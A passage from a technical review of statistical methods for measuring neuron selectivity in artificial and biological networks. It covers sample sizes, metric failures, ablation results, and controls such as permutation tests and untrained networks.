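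A second simulation used 1,000 candidate concepts per neuron, with frequencies between 0.01 and 10 per cent, and selected the concept with the highest measured similarity. The gap between that concept and the truly best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n for every score, as the theory predicts.

They also labelled neurons in an image classifier using between 100 and 50,000 photographs. One neuron received the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" at different dataset sizes. They report that the labels became more accurate with more photographs, but they show only a few examples.

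Yan and colleagues note that their bound ignores relationships between concepts. If "dog" and "spaniel" have nearly the same exemplars, their errors will be nearly the same too, so treating them as separate chances of error makes the margin wider than necessary.

### Enough for which question?

Three dog photographs can be enough to tell a good dog detector from a neuron that fires at random. Suppose the detector fires on 90 per cent of dogs and the random neuron fires on 2 per cent of all inputs. The detector will fire on at least two of the three photographs 97 per cent of the time, and the random neuron only 0.12 per cent of the time. In a search of 10,000 random neurons, about 12 would still pass. Telling a detector with 90 per cent recall from one with 80 per cent takes about 200 photographs for each, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

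*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a small sample to score latents from a model that predicts protein structures. In each trial, a judge sees four excerpts that belong to a latent and one that doesn't, and tries to find the odd one out. The paper calls a latent interpretable if the judge succeeds at least half the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Each latent had at least 24 trials, and guessing would produce 12 or more successes in 24 trials less than once in 1,000 attempts. That is enough to show that the judge beats chance, which is easier than measuring the success rate precisely. The true rate for a latent with 12 successes in 24 trials could be anywhere from 29 to 71 per cent.

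Other researchers use even fewer inputs for each unit. They commonly have a language model describe a unit from its top inputs, then test whether the description predicts which other inputs activate it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests each description on ten active and ten silent examples, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four of each. Both report averages over many units, which are much more precise than individual scores. *Sparse Transformer* found an average accuracy of 0.866 across 100 neurons in its sparse model and 0.605 in a comparable dense one, a gap too large for sampling noise to explain. For a single neuron, 17 correct answers out of 20 are consistent with a true accuracy of 0.62 to 0.97. Four correct answers out of four are consistent with a true rate as low as 0.47 (a one-sided limit).

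*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these individual scores depend on the examples by scoring the same SAE latents on several random selections of activating text. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the selection accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in one common score, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 per cent. For three of the four scores tested, the ten best latents on one selection had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another, even though average scores were mostly stable.

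Raising the minimum number of examples excludes more latents. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples for each latent, they lost 51 per cent of the latents in a larger model, Apertus-8B. Such a rule also makes the remaining latents unrepresentative, because it removes the ones that fire least often.

### What a neuron's silence can prove

The earlier limit of 39 per cent, from six silent photographs of sofas without dogs, is one case of a general formula. If a neuron fires on none of n exemplars, the highest true firing rate consistent with that result is

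1 − 0.05^(1/n),

using a one-sided 95 per cent limit. This is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Exemplars without a response | Highest consistent firing rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A neuron that doesn't fire on any of ten sofa photographs could therefore still fire on a quarter of all sofas. These limits apply to one concept chosen in advance. If we make the same claim about 49 other concepts at once, each with ten exemplars, the limit rises to 50 per cent. Lowering it to 10 per cent would take 66 exemplars of each concept.

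No response to exemplars of many concepts gives stronger evidence about small, evenly spread responses. Suppose a neuron fires on nine of ten dogs and on none of the 490 exemplars of the other 49 concepts. If its firing rate is the same for all 49, that rate is at most 0.6 per cent. Even so low a rate adds up over 49 concepts. The measured entropy of the neuron's firing rates is 0, but if it responded to 90 per cent of dogs and 0.6 per cent of everything else, the true entropy would be 1.53 nats, higher than the 1.39 nats of a neuron that responded equally to four concepts.

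### Concept cells and a hundred pictures

Neuroscientists faced this problem when they found extremely selective cells in the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and landmarks. In later sessions, they showed several different views of whatever had produced a response, with about 89 pictures per session.

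Of 993 recorded units (single cells or small groups of cells), 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, these responded to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures they were shown. Fifty-one units responded consistently to different pictures of a particular person, landmark, animal or object. The best-known unit fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and did not respond significantly to the other 80, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Researchers now call such cells "concept cells".

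Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each cell responds to more than one thing. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects, and the sessions tested only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned that argument into an estimate. They analysed 1,425 units from 34 sessions, with an average of 42 units and 88 pictures per session. If each unit responded to just one of 10,000 familiar objects, random pictures would activate about 0.4 units per session, but the observed average was 7.9. Part of the difference could be because the experimenters favoured pictures of people and places that the patients knew.

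Waydo and colleagues assumed that every unit responds to the same unknown fraction of objects, called the sparseness. They started by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to find which values best explained the responses in each session, and averaged the results.

With their stricter definition of a response, the mean estimate of sparseness was 0.54 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that the true value was below 1.4 per cent. With a looser definition, the mean was 1.2 per cent. They concluded that sparseness was most likely between 0.2 and 1 per cent. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so a unit with a sparseness of 0.54 per cent would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

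The estimate depends on which units are included. At a sparseness of 0.54 per cent, the model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, twice as many as the experimenters found. This may be because some units respond to many objects and others to none. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean sparseness rose to 0.9 per cent. But electrodes miss cells that never fire during a session, so Waydo and colleagues regard their result as an upper limit on the true sparseness.

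Pooling units gives a much better estimate of average sparseness than any single unit could, but it doesn't narrow the limits for each unit. A unit that responds to one of 100 random pictures could respond to as many as 4.7 per cent of all objects, however many other units are recorded. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units from 25 patients, but still used 100 pictures, ten for each of ten categories. With ten exemplars of a category, the limits for an individual unit are the same as in the tables above.

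### Exemplars that are not independent

The sample sizes so far assume independent exemplars, which tokens from one document or photographs of one dog are not. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of exemplars in each group and ρ is now the correlation between exemplars in the same group. Dividing the total number of exemplars by the design effect gives the number of independent exemplars they are worth.

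If a sample has ten documents of 100 tokens each, and tokens within a document have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7. The 1,000 tokens then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. The Hoeffding margin for recall is about 0.24 with 33 independent tokens, compared with 0.04 if all 1,000 are treated as independent.

| Documents | Tokens per document | Total tokens | Equivalent independent tokens |
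|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.3, ten documents are equivalent to at most 33 independent tokens, however long the documents are. For documents of a given length, the equivalent number of independent tokens grows in proportion to the number of documents. Matching 184 independent exemplars would take about 57 documents of 100 tokens each.

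The correlation, ρ, differs between neurons. A neuron that detects commas may respond similarly in every document, while one that detects legal language may fire throughout a contract and nowhere else. Researchers can estimate ρ from the activations, but an estimate from only ten documents will be poor. Counting each document once is equivalent to setting ρ to 1, and is the safer choice, including for entropy scores.

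### Spending a labelling budget

A researcher can usually record an artificial neuron's activation on millions of inputs easily. Labels are scarce, so it matters which inputs the researcher labels and for which concepts.

With a fixed number of labelled inputs, studying more concepts leaves fewer exemplars for each. If each input has one label, 10,000 inputs could provide ten exemplars for each of 1,000 concepts, with a simultaneous Hoeffding margin of 0.73 for recall, or 200 exemplars for each of 50 concepts, with a margin of 0.14. The first dataset is useful only for suggesting which concepts to study, while the second can support claims about firing rates, provided that the shorter list includes the right concepts.

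Random labelling is wasteful when a concept is rare. If a concept appears in one photograph in 1,000, a random sample of 90 contains no exemplars 91 per cent of the time. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* while measuring the correlation between a neuron's activation and a concept's presence. They estimated that having three people label every photograph in their dataset would cost about $600 per neuron-description pair.

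Their solution is importance sampling, which selects informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. It has three steps:

1. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates how likely each photograph is to contain the concept.
2. The researcher selects photographs with probability roughly proportional to the size of the product of two numbers: the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate, each measured in standard deviations from its average.
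3. After people label the selected photographs, the researcher weights each one by the inverse of how much its chance of selection was raised. A photograph that was 20 times as likely to be selected as in a random sample gets a weight of 1/20.

This method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as random sampling to reach the same error. The reduction appeared in simulations and in a test with paid raters, although that test covered only five neurons with clear concepts. Selecting photographs by activation alone, without SigLIP, gave a smaller reduction but was still much better than random sampling.

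Recall is especially hard to measure from activation alone. Suppose a neuron fires on 500 of 50,000 photographs, and 45 of those 500 show dogs. A researcher labels 100 of the other 49,500 photographs and finds no dogs. That result is consistent with up to 2.95 per cent of the 49,500 showing dogs, or about 1,460 missed dogs. The neuron's recall could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 100 per cent. A guide such as SigLIP can direct the labelling towards photographs that probably contain dogs but didn't activate the neuron.

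The guide has to be reasonably good. If it gives a dog photograph a very low probability, the researcher will rarely select that photograph, and its weight will be enormous when it does appear. If the researcher instead collects exemplars through an image search and doesn't weight them, the search may find mainly typical dogs, and the recall will describe only those.

Labels can also be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters made mistakes 13 per cent of the time. If a concept appears in one photograph in 1,000, a rater labelling 1,000 random photographs would mark about 130 that don't contain it and about one that does. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with SigLIP's estimate. If two raters both see a dog in a photograph, the combined probability that it contains one is 31 per cent when SigLIP's estimate is 1 per cent, and 98 per cent when SigLIP's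 estimate is 50 per cent.

This reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. For most budgets, one or two raters per photograph gave the best results, so labelling more photographs was better than collecting more ratings of the same ones. The final study used 90 photographs with two raters each and had an expected error of 12 to 16 per cent of the true correlation. It cost $0.72 per pair, or $720 for all 1,000 pairs, compared with an estimated $108,000 without these methods.

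For text, a language model can write new exemplars of a rare concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses generated passages to test whether latents respond reliably to the kind of text that activates them. Eight latents with interpretability scores above 0.9 responded to none of their generated passages. For three of them, the paper suggests that the passages were flawed because they began immediately with the text meant to activate the latent. With ten passages per latent, a complete lack of responses is also consistent with a true response rate of up to 26 per cent.

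Researchers can also collect labels in stages. Yan and colleagues suggest adding data until the effective sample size reaches a chosen target, which is safe because the stopping point doesn't depend on the result. Stopping as soon as a neuron looks selective produces more false positives. For normally distributed data, checking for significance at the 5 per cent level after each of ten equal batches gives about a 19 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes tests that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. These test whether switching off a latent changes the model's behaviour, rather than whether the latent matches a label, but similar tests for firing rates could save labels by ending early for neurons with clear results.

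## Which faults stay however large the dataset is?

More data makes a score more precise, but it doesn't change what the score measures. If a score uses only a neuron's strongest responses, it leaves out the weaker ones even with a million exemplars per concept. A larger dataset also can't supply a concept the researcher left off the list, or show whether the network uses a neuron's response.

### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

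Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared selectivity measures on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They recorded 5,210 units on 721,536 photographs, an average of more than 700 for each of 1,000 object classes.

Earlier researchers had used three different measures and reached conflicting conclusions. The strictest is localist selectivity, which requires every image of a class to activate the unit more than any other image does. Bowers and colleagues had found such units in small networks that memorise lists of words. Zhou and colleagues used precision, the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that show the same thing, and called a unit an "object detector" if its precision was above 0.75. Morcos and colleagues used class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), which compares two averages:

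CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other),

where μ_A is the unit's average activation on images of class A, and μ_other is its average on all other images. If no activation is negative, a unit that responds only to class A scores 1.

Gale and colleagues found no localist units in AlexNet. Yet in one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed had a CCMAS above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (2019), a shorter comparison from the same project, also found no localist units.

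Unit 1199 in layer fc6 scores highly as a detector of Monarch butterflies, with a precision of 0.98 and a CCMAS of 0.92, even though 72 of the dataset's 1,241 Monarch photographs don't activate it at all. Its precision is based on only the top 60 images, 59 of which are Monarchs.

A lower threshold would catch more Monarchs but also more images of other things. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues used the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. They report that more than 99 per cent of the images above this threshold weren't Monarchs. Their other figures imply a slightly lower share, at most about 98.7 per cent, which is still nearly all of them.

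The top-60 list hides these errors because it covers less than 0.01 per cent of the dataset. Adding photographs without lengthening the list would make it even less representative.

CCMAS averages over the other images, which obscures how much they activate the unit in total. A score of 0.92 means that the average Monarch image activates the unit 24 times as much as the average other image. But there are about 580 other images for every Monarch image, so the other images account for about 96 per cent of the unit's total activation.

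Entropy scores for this unit differ just as widely, and small samples can't explain the gap. The entropy of its top-60 list is at most 0.08 nats, which indicates almost perfect selectivity. If all classes were about the same size, Monarchs would have only 2.3 per cent of the activation mass after dividing by the number of exemplars. No class has a larger share, so the mass entropy is at least 3.75 nats, as high as for a neuron that responds equally to more than 40 classes.

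The 99 per cent figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because it partly reflects how rare Monarchs are in the dataset. The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, also responds to Monarchs, and its reported figure is also above 99 per cent. If half of the photographs showed Monarchs, more than 90 per cent of the images above its threshold would show Monarchs. Precision therefore depends on the mix of images in the dataset, and collecting more images in the same proportions won't change it.

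The measures can even give different results for what a unit responds to. Gale and colleagues used a second network to generate images that strongly activate one unit, and people described these images as "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most also showed a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, propose two tests for scores that measure how well a concept describes a neuron. Each test takes a concept that fits the neuron and corrupts its labels, which should make a useful score fall.

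The **missing-labels test** removes the concept's label from a random half of its exemplars to imitate a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The **extra-labels test** adds the label to random other inputs, doubling the number of exemplars, to imitate a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 photographs show dogs, and a perfect detector fires on only those 10. Every score in the table starts at 1.

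| Score | Half the dog labels removed | Dog labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1 | Fails extra-labels test |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | Fails missing-labels test |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | Fails both |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9997 | 0.75 | Fails missing-labels test |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passes |

Precision and recall have the same meanings as in the previous section. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Balanced accuracy here is the average of recall and the share of non-dog photographs on which the neuron is inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues call this "inverse balanced accuracy", and the version they call "balanced accuracy" fails the extra-labels test instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only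 when both are high.

Recall fails the first test because the neuron still fires on all five photographs labelled as dogs. Precision fails the second because all ten photographs the neuron fires on are still labelled. F1 and intersection over union pass because they count both firings without labels and labels without firings, and leave out the thousands of photographs with neither.

Informedness, the summary Gale and colleagues prefer, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it has the same weakness. For the dog detector, it would fall by only 0.0005 if half the labels disappeared. It is good for finding units that miss most of a class, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a rare concept from a random half of its examples.

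Oikarinen and colleagues also ran both tests on real neurons from image and language models, in eight settings. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of neurons. Five of the 18 scores passed everything: F1, intersection over union, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. In the missing-labels test, recall fell for 46 per cent of neurons and accuracy for 24 per cent.

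The tests are meant as a minimum standard, and a metric that passes them can still be unreliable, as cosine similarity shows. In a separate experiment, it identified the correct concepts for a set of neurons well, but it almost always failed once 1 was added to every activation. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the average first.

Entropy scores cover a whole set of concepts rather than one description, so they weren't among the 18, but they have some of the same problems. The entropy of firing rates depends on recall for each concept, so randomly removing half of the dog labels wouldn't change it on average. Top-k entropy uses only the labels of the top inputs, so if those are all dogs, adding dog labels to other photographs has no effect.

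### Accuracy settles quickly on an uninformative number

Accuracy had the smallest error in Yan and colleagues' simulations of how scores settle as data grows, yet it fails both tests. The small error and the failures have the same cause. Even a neuron that never fires has an accuracy close to 1 for a rare concept, which leaves little room for error or for differences between concepts.

In the dog example, removing half the labels lowers accuracy by 0.0005. Yan and colleagues' margin for a single concept would shrink to that size only with about 7.4 million inputs. The actual error is usually much smaller than this guaranteed margin, so a researcher might need far fewer inputs. With enough data, a perfect detector would score higher on accuracy with the correct labels.

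Removing correct labels might not lower an imperfect detector's accuracy, however large the dataset is. Suppose the neuron fires on four of the ten dogs and on nothing else. The six missed dogs give an accuracy of 0.9994. With half the labels removed, the average number of mismatches falls to five and accuracy rises to 0.9995. With no labels at all, it rises to 0.9996. Whenever a neuron fires on fewer than half of a concept's exemplars, accuracy is higher with the damaged labels, and a larger dataset only makes this result more certain.

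### Four ways to find face-selective units

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, tested how well four measures agree on which units respond to faces in a version of VGG-16, an image network, trained to recognise both faces and objects. Two of the measures were statistical significance tests. The third was an index that picks out units responding roughly twice as strongly to faces as to other things, and the fourth was d-prime, which compares the gap between two average responses with the spread of the responses.

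The index classified up to 20 per cent of units as face-selective, while the other measures classified no more than 3 per cent. For whole channels, d-prime classified the most, at up to 35 per cent. These results differ partly because of the cut-offs. The significance tests would also classify more units as selective as the number of images grew, whereas the index would settle at a fixed value.

Lado and Dobs then ranked channels by how much removing each one affected face recognition. The face index matched this ranking best, but its correlation was −0.29, so it would account for only about 8 per cent of the variation. The minus sign probably means that they gave the most important channel the lowest rank number.

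Groups of 96 channels chosen by each measure were about equally good for identifying individual faces. This is only weak evidence that the measures are interchangeable, because even randomly chosen neurons can contain a lot of information about a target.

### The score depends on the list of concepts

A detector whose concept is missing from the list can look diffuse, as the fur latent did earlier. If the list contains only dog, car, tree and bread, a perfect fox detector fires on them only by mistake. If those mistakes are equally common for all four, its entropy approaches the maximum, ln 4, as the dataset grows. More data therefore makes the researcher more confident, wrongly, that the neuron is diffuse.

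Gale and colleagues raise a similar possibility for unit 1199, which they think responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If that feature were, for example, an orange-and-black pattern, the unit could be excellent at detecting the pattern and still be a poor Monarch detector.

The number of concepts also affects the scores. The next table compares two neurons. The first has an average activation of 9 for dogs, 7 for cats and 0 for everything else. The second is a noisy dog detector that fires on 90 per cent of dogs and 2 per cent of everything else. The index has the same form as CCMAS and is calculated with every concept equally common. The entropy is divided by its maximum, so low values mean that a neuron is selective.

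| Concept set | Dog-and-cat neuron: index | Dog-and-cat neuron: entropy | Noisy dog detector: index | Noisy dog detector: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Dog and 8 others, no cat | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Dog, cat and 8 others | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Dog, cat and 98 others | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Leaving cats out of the concept set makes the dog-and-cat neuron look like a perfect dog detector. Adding concepts it doesn't respond to also makes it look more selective, while the noisy dog detector's entropy rises because its false alarms add up. With ten concepts, the two neurons look about equally selective by entropy, but with 100 the dog-and-cat neuron looks much more selective. Shrinking a concept set can therefore raise or lower apparent selectivity, depending on which concepts are removed.

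A neuron's entropy also depends on how detailed the labels are, so the same neuron can have different scores that are each correct for their labels. If the labels are "mammal", "vehicle" and "food", the dog-and-cat neuron has an entropy of 0. If they name individual species, its entropy is about 0.69 nats, and a researcher may call it polysemantic.

Additional labels can sometimes narrow the choice. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Precision is perfect for "pet" and "animal", and recall is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Only "pet" has both, which gives it an intersection over union of 1. The neuron doesn't fire on the bear or the monkey, which also rules out "mammal". But a researcher who never listed "pet" would have to choose between descriptions that are all partly wrong.

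To check whether random label changes model this problem fairly, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced them with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Most results barely changed. One exception was their version of balanced accuracy, which still failed the test even though its score fell for 65 per cent of neurons with real broader categories, compared with none with random extra labels.

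A single score also leaves out differences in how a unit responds to the other concepts. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, describes a unit in a word-memory network that is highly selective for the letter "l". The unit also has intermediate activations for all words beginning with "d" and very low ones for all words beginning with "b". A score that compares "l" with everything else groups the "d" and "b" words together and so misses this pattern.

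### Does selectivity show what a neuron does?

Researchers usually test a neuron's function by switching it off (ablation) and measuring how the network's performance changes. The results often don't match the neuron's selectivity. In Martin's experiments, the class for which a unit mattered most was rarely the class for which it was most selective.

Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Martin describes a wheel-selective unit, studied by Zhou and colleagues, whose removal lowered an image classifier's overall accuracy by only 0.2 per cent but lowered its accuracy on Model T Fords by 41 per cent and on bicycles by 31 per cent. With 1,000 equally common classes, misclassifying every image in one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

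A neuron can also contain information that is present elsewhere in the network. Radford and colleagues found a unit in a language model that separated positive from negative product reviews with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent for the whole model. When Donnelly and Roegiest repeated the work, removing their version of this "sentiment neuron" made almost no difference, and a classifier using 100 random units predicted sentiment better than the neuron.

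Duplicate detectors don't explain every such result. Bowers and colleagues removed 33 units, one at a time, from networks that had memorised words. Each unit had seemed localist for a letter, but only three removals had the effect expected of losing a dedicated letter detector. In those three cases, the network failed on at least 97 per cent of words containing the letter and fewer than 1 per cent of the rest. Eight removals had no effect. Martin points out that four of those eight units were the only localist unit for their letter, so no other localist unit could have taken over, though less selective units may have.

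Disabling one neuron leaves the same information in any other neurons that carry it, while removing a whole direction in activation space removes it from all of them. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Disabling it changed the model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the direction for the same distinction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size.

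Groups of selective neurons often matter more than random groups. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) used an entropy score to find class-specific neurons in an audio model. Switching off 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than switching off random neurons. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing face-selective units impaired the model's face recognition, and stimulating them made it report faces. These experiments used the most selective 10 per cent of units, so they support a role for the group rather than for each unit in it.

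Switching off selective neurons can improve performance. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) identified neurons tied to the roles that words play in a sentence. Removing the "time" neurons consistently made the models worse at recognising expressions of time. In medium-sized models, however, removing the "agent" neurons improved recognition of agents (who performs an action) by 14.4 per cent, so these neurons apparently interfered with recognising the role they were selective for.

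All of these experiments remove neurons from a network that has already learned to use them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead changed selectivity during training. They computed an index like CCMAS for every unit and rewarded the network for lowering or raising the average. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. On another dataset, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 with only a 2 per cent change in accuracy. Training for higher selectivity made the networks perform worse.

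Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of units and found that their selectivity had fallen too, which suggests that the networks had not just moved their selectivity from single units to combinations. Image classifiers can therefore work well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. Selective units may still play a role in ordinary networks, because a network trained without them may solve the same task in a different way. The index also measures selectivity for whole object classes, so a unit could score low and still respond to one specific thing, such as fur or wheels.

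## How can a researcher test whether a score means anything at a given dataset size?

A researcher can run the score on artificial neurons whose selectivity is already known and on labels that carry no information, then check whether the scores of real neurons stay about the same with different data and settings. The artificial neurons come first because a score that is wrong for them can't be trusted for real ones.

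The worked example uses an invented dataset of 160 photographs, each showing one of 20 concepts, with eight photographs per concept. A researcher scores each of the 1,000 neurons in a layer by the entropy of the concepts in its top-k list. Entropies are in nats, so the maximum for 20 concepts is ln 20, or 3.00.

### Planting neurons with known answers

A researcher can make an artificial neuron by reassigning a real neuron's 160 recorded activations to different photographs. Assigning the eight highest to the dog photographs and the rest at random makes a perfect dog detector. Assigning all 160 at random makes a diffuse neuron. Both keep the original activation values, so they fire equally often.

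The researcher then runs both through the same code as the real neurons, including any filters and tie-breaking rules. Because scores vary by chance, the researcher needs a few hundred random arrangements of each to see the range. If the two ranges overlap substantially, as they would with only one exemplar per concept, the researcher should stop.

A test that uses only the extremes can miss a serious fault, so it helps to plant neurons with two meanings as well. The table gives average scores for the invented dataset.

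| Planted neuron | Top-20 entropy | Top-8 entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs only | 1.97 | 0 |
| Dogs and bread, equally strong | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| Dogs, with a weaker response to bread | 1.31 | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2.49 | 1.88 |

With a list of 20, the dog detector and the diffuse neuron are about half a nat apart and their ranges barely overlap. A researcher who planted only those two neurons would keep using the score. But both two-concept neurons score lower than the dog detector, so a search for the lowest scores would find the wrong neurons. A list of eight corrects the order, but it still can't distinguish the dog detector from a neuron with a weaker second meaning.

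For scores based on firings, the planted neurons must fire as often as the real ones. A latent that fires at random on two of the 160 photographs has a 4.4 per cent chance of scoring 0, which happens when both firings land on the same concept. With four firings, the chance is 0.005 per cent. In a layer of 10,000 such latents, about 440 would look perfectly selective if each fired twice. If each fired four times, there would be only about one in every two such layers. A researcher can therefore plant latents at several firing counts to find out how many firings to require.

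This check has partial precedents. The simulations by Yan and colleagues used artificial neurons with known similarities to concepts. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) came closer to this check in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, which studies "Rosetta Neurons", neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. To find these neurons, the researchers run the same inputs through two models and correlate every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They keep a pair if each neuron is the other's best match.

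One research team tested an explanation of its results by building pairs of artificial networks in which each neuron mixed one assigned feature with a known amount of interference. The team's usual matching procedure recovered the predicted growth in matches with network size. With between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs, the fitted exponents were within about 0.05 of the theoretical values. However, the artificial activations followed the theory's assumptions, so this tested the matching procedure more than the theory.

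Planted neurons have a similar limit. They show whether a score works on clear cases, but real neurons may have faint, graded or overlapping responses that the planted set doesn't include.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates the null distribution, the scores expected when neurons and concepts are unrelated. The researcher keeps the activations fixed, shuffles the labels across the inputs, recomputes every score and repeats this many times. A score from the original labels fails the test if shuffled labels often produce one at least as extreme.

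Knauer and colleagues used this test in ConceptTracer, their tool for finding neurons in TabPFN that are tied to medical diagnoses. The tool scores each pairing of a neuron and a diagnosis by their normalised mutual information, and by that value's share of the neuron's total for all diagnoses. They shuffled the patients' records as whole rows, so a record with codes for both heart failure and high blood pressure kept both.

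Shuffling each label separately would break these combinations and make some coincidences look far too unlikely. Suppose all eight dogs in the invented dataset are on leads, and the researcher adds "lead" as a label. A diffuse neuron has at least three dogs in its top-8 list 0.41 per cent of the time. Whenever it does, the same photographs give it at least three leads. Shuffling whole rows preserves this link, so the test correctly gives a 0.41 per cent chance of an apparent response to both. Separate shuffles put the chance at 0.0017 per cent, about 240 times lower, so a diffuse neuron with three dogs in its list by chance would look like strong evidence of two meanings.

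Knauer and colleagues also correct for the number of scores they test. After each shuffle, they record the highest score across all neurons and diagnoses, and they compare each real score with these maxima. This accounts for correlations between neurons, because the shuffle leaves their activations unchanged. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of shuffles. It is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

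A permutation test also assumes that any input could have had any other input's labels. Repeated visits by one patient violate this assumption. The hospital data used for ConceptTracer had 353,150 training visits from 182,588 patients, although the smaller samples used for the tests probably contained fewer repeats. It is safer to keep all of a patient's visits, or all passages from one document, together when shuffling.

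In the invented dataset, a diffuse neuron's top-8 entropy is 0.97 or lower about 3.5 times in 100,000. If the 1,000 neurons were independent, about 3.4 per cent of shuffles would produce at least one score that low, so 0.97 is a reasonable cut-off. A neuron that passes the test is related to the labels, but it may still respond to several of them. For example, a list of four dogs, three cars and a tree also scores 0.97. The test also would not reveal the reversed order with a list of 20, because the two-concept neurons would pass even more easily than the dog detector.

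It also matters which way a score moves when its inputs are random. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sort the texts that activate a neuron into five clusters and have a language model describe each one. If the descriptions have little in common, they call the neuron polysemantic. When they assigned descriptions at random, the similarity was well below its value under the real assignment. This is reassuring about their method, but it also means that a faulty pipeline producing meaningless descriptions would make every neuron look polysemantic.

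### Scoring an untrained network

Real labels are connected to simple properties of the photographs, such as brightness, and shuffling the labels removes that connection. Ski photographs contain a lot of snow, so a neuron that responds to bright images may have several ski photographs in its top list even if the network has learned nothing about skis. To check for this, the researcher can give the same architecture several sets of random weights, run the same inputs through each untrained network and apply the same score.

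If untrained neurons reach low scores about as often as trained ones, the score reflects properties of the data or the architecture. Suppose 60 neurons in the invented layer score 0.97 or lower, and an average of eight do in the untrained copies. Training must have contributed to most of the 60, but the researcher can't assume they are all interesting.

Dravid and colleagues used untrained networks as a control because larger networks have more neurons and so more possible matches. In trained networks, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew steadily with network size. In untrained language and image models, they found only a marginal number of matches and no consistent growth across three sets of random weights. They also shuffled the input positions for one of the two trained models, which left only about 20 to 100 matches and again no systematic growth. Shuffling individual positions broke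 up runs of similar text within documents, so shuffling whole documents would have been a stricter test.

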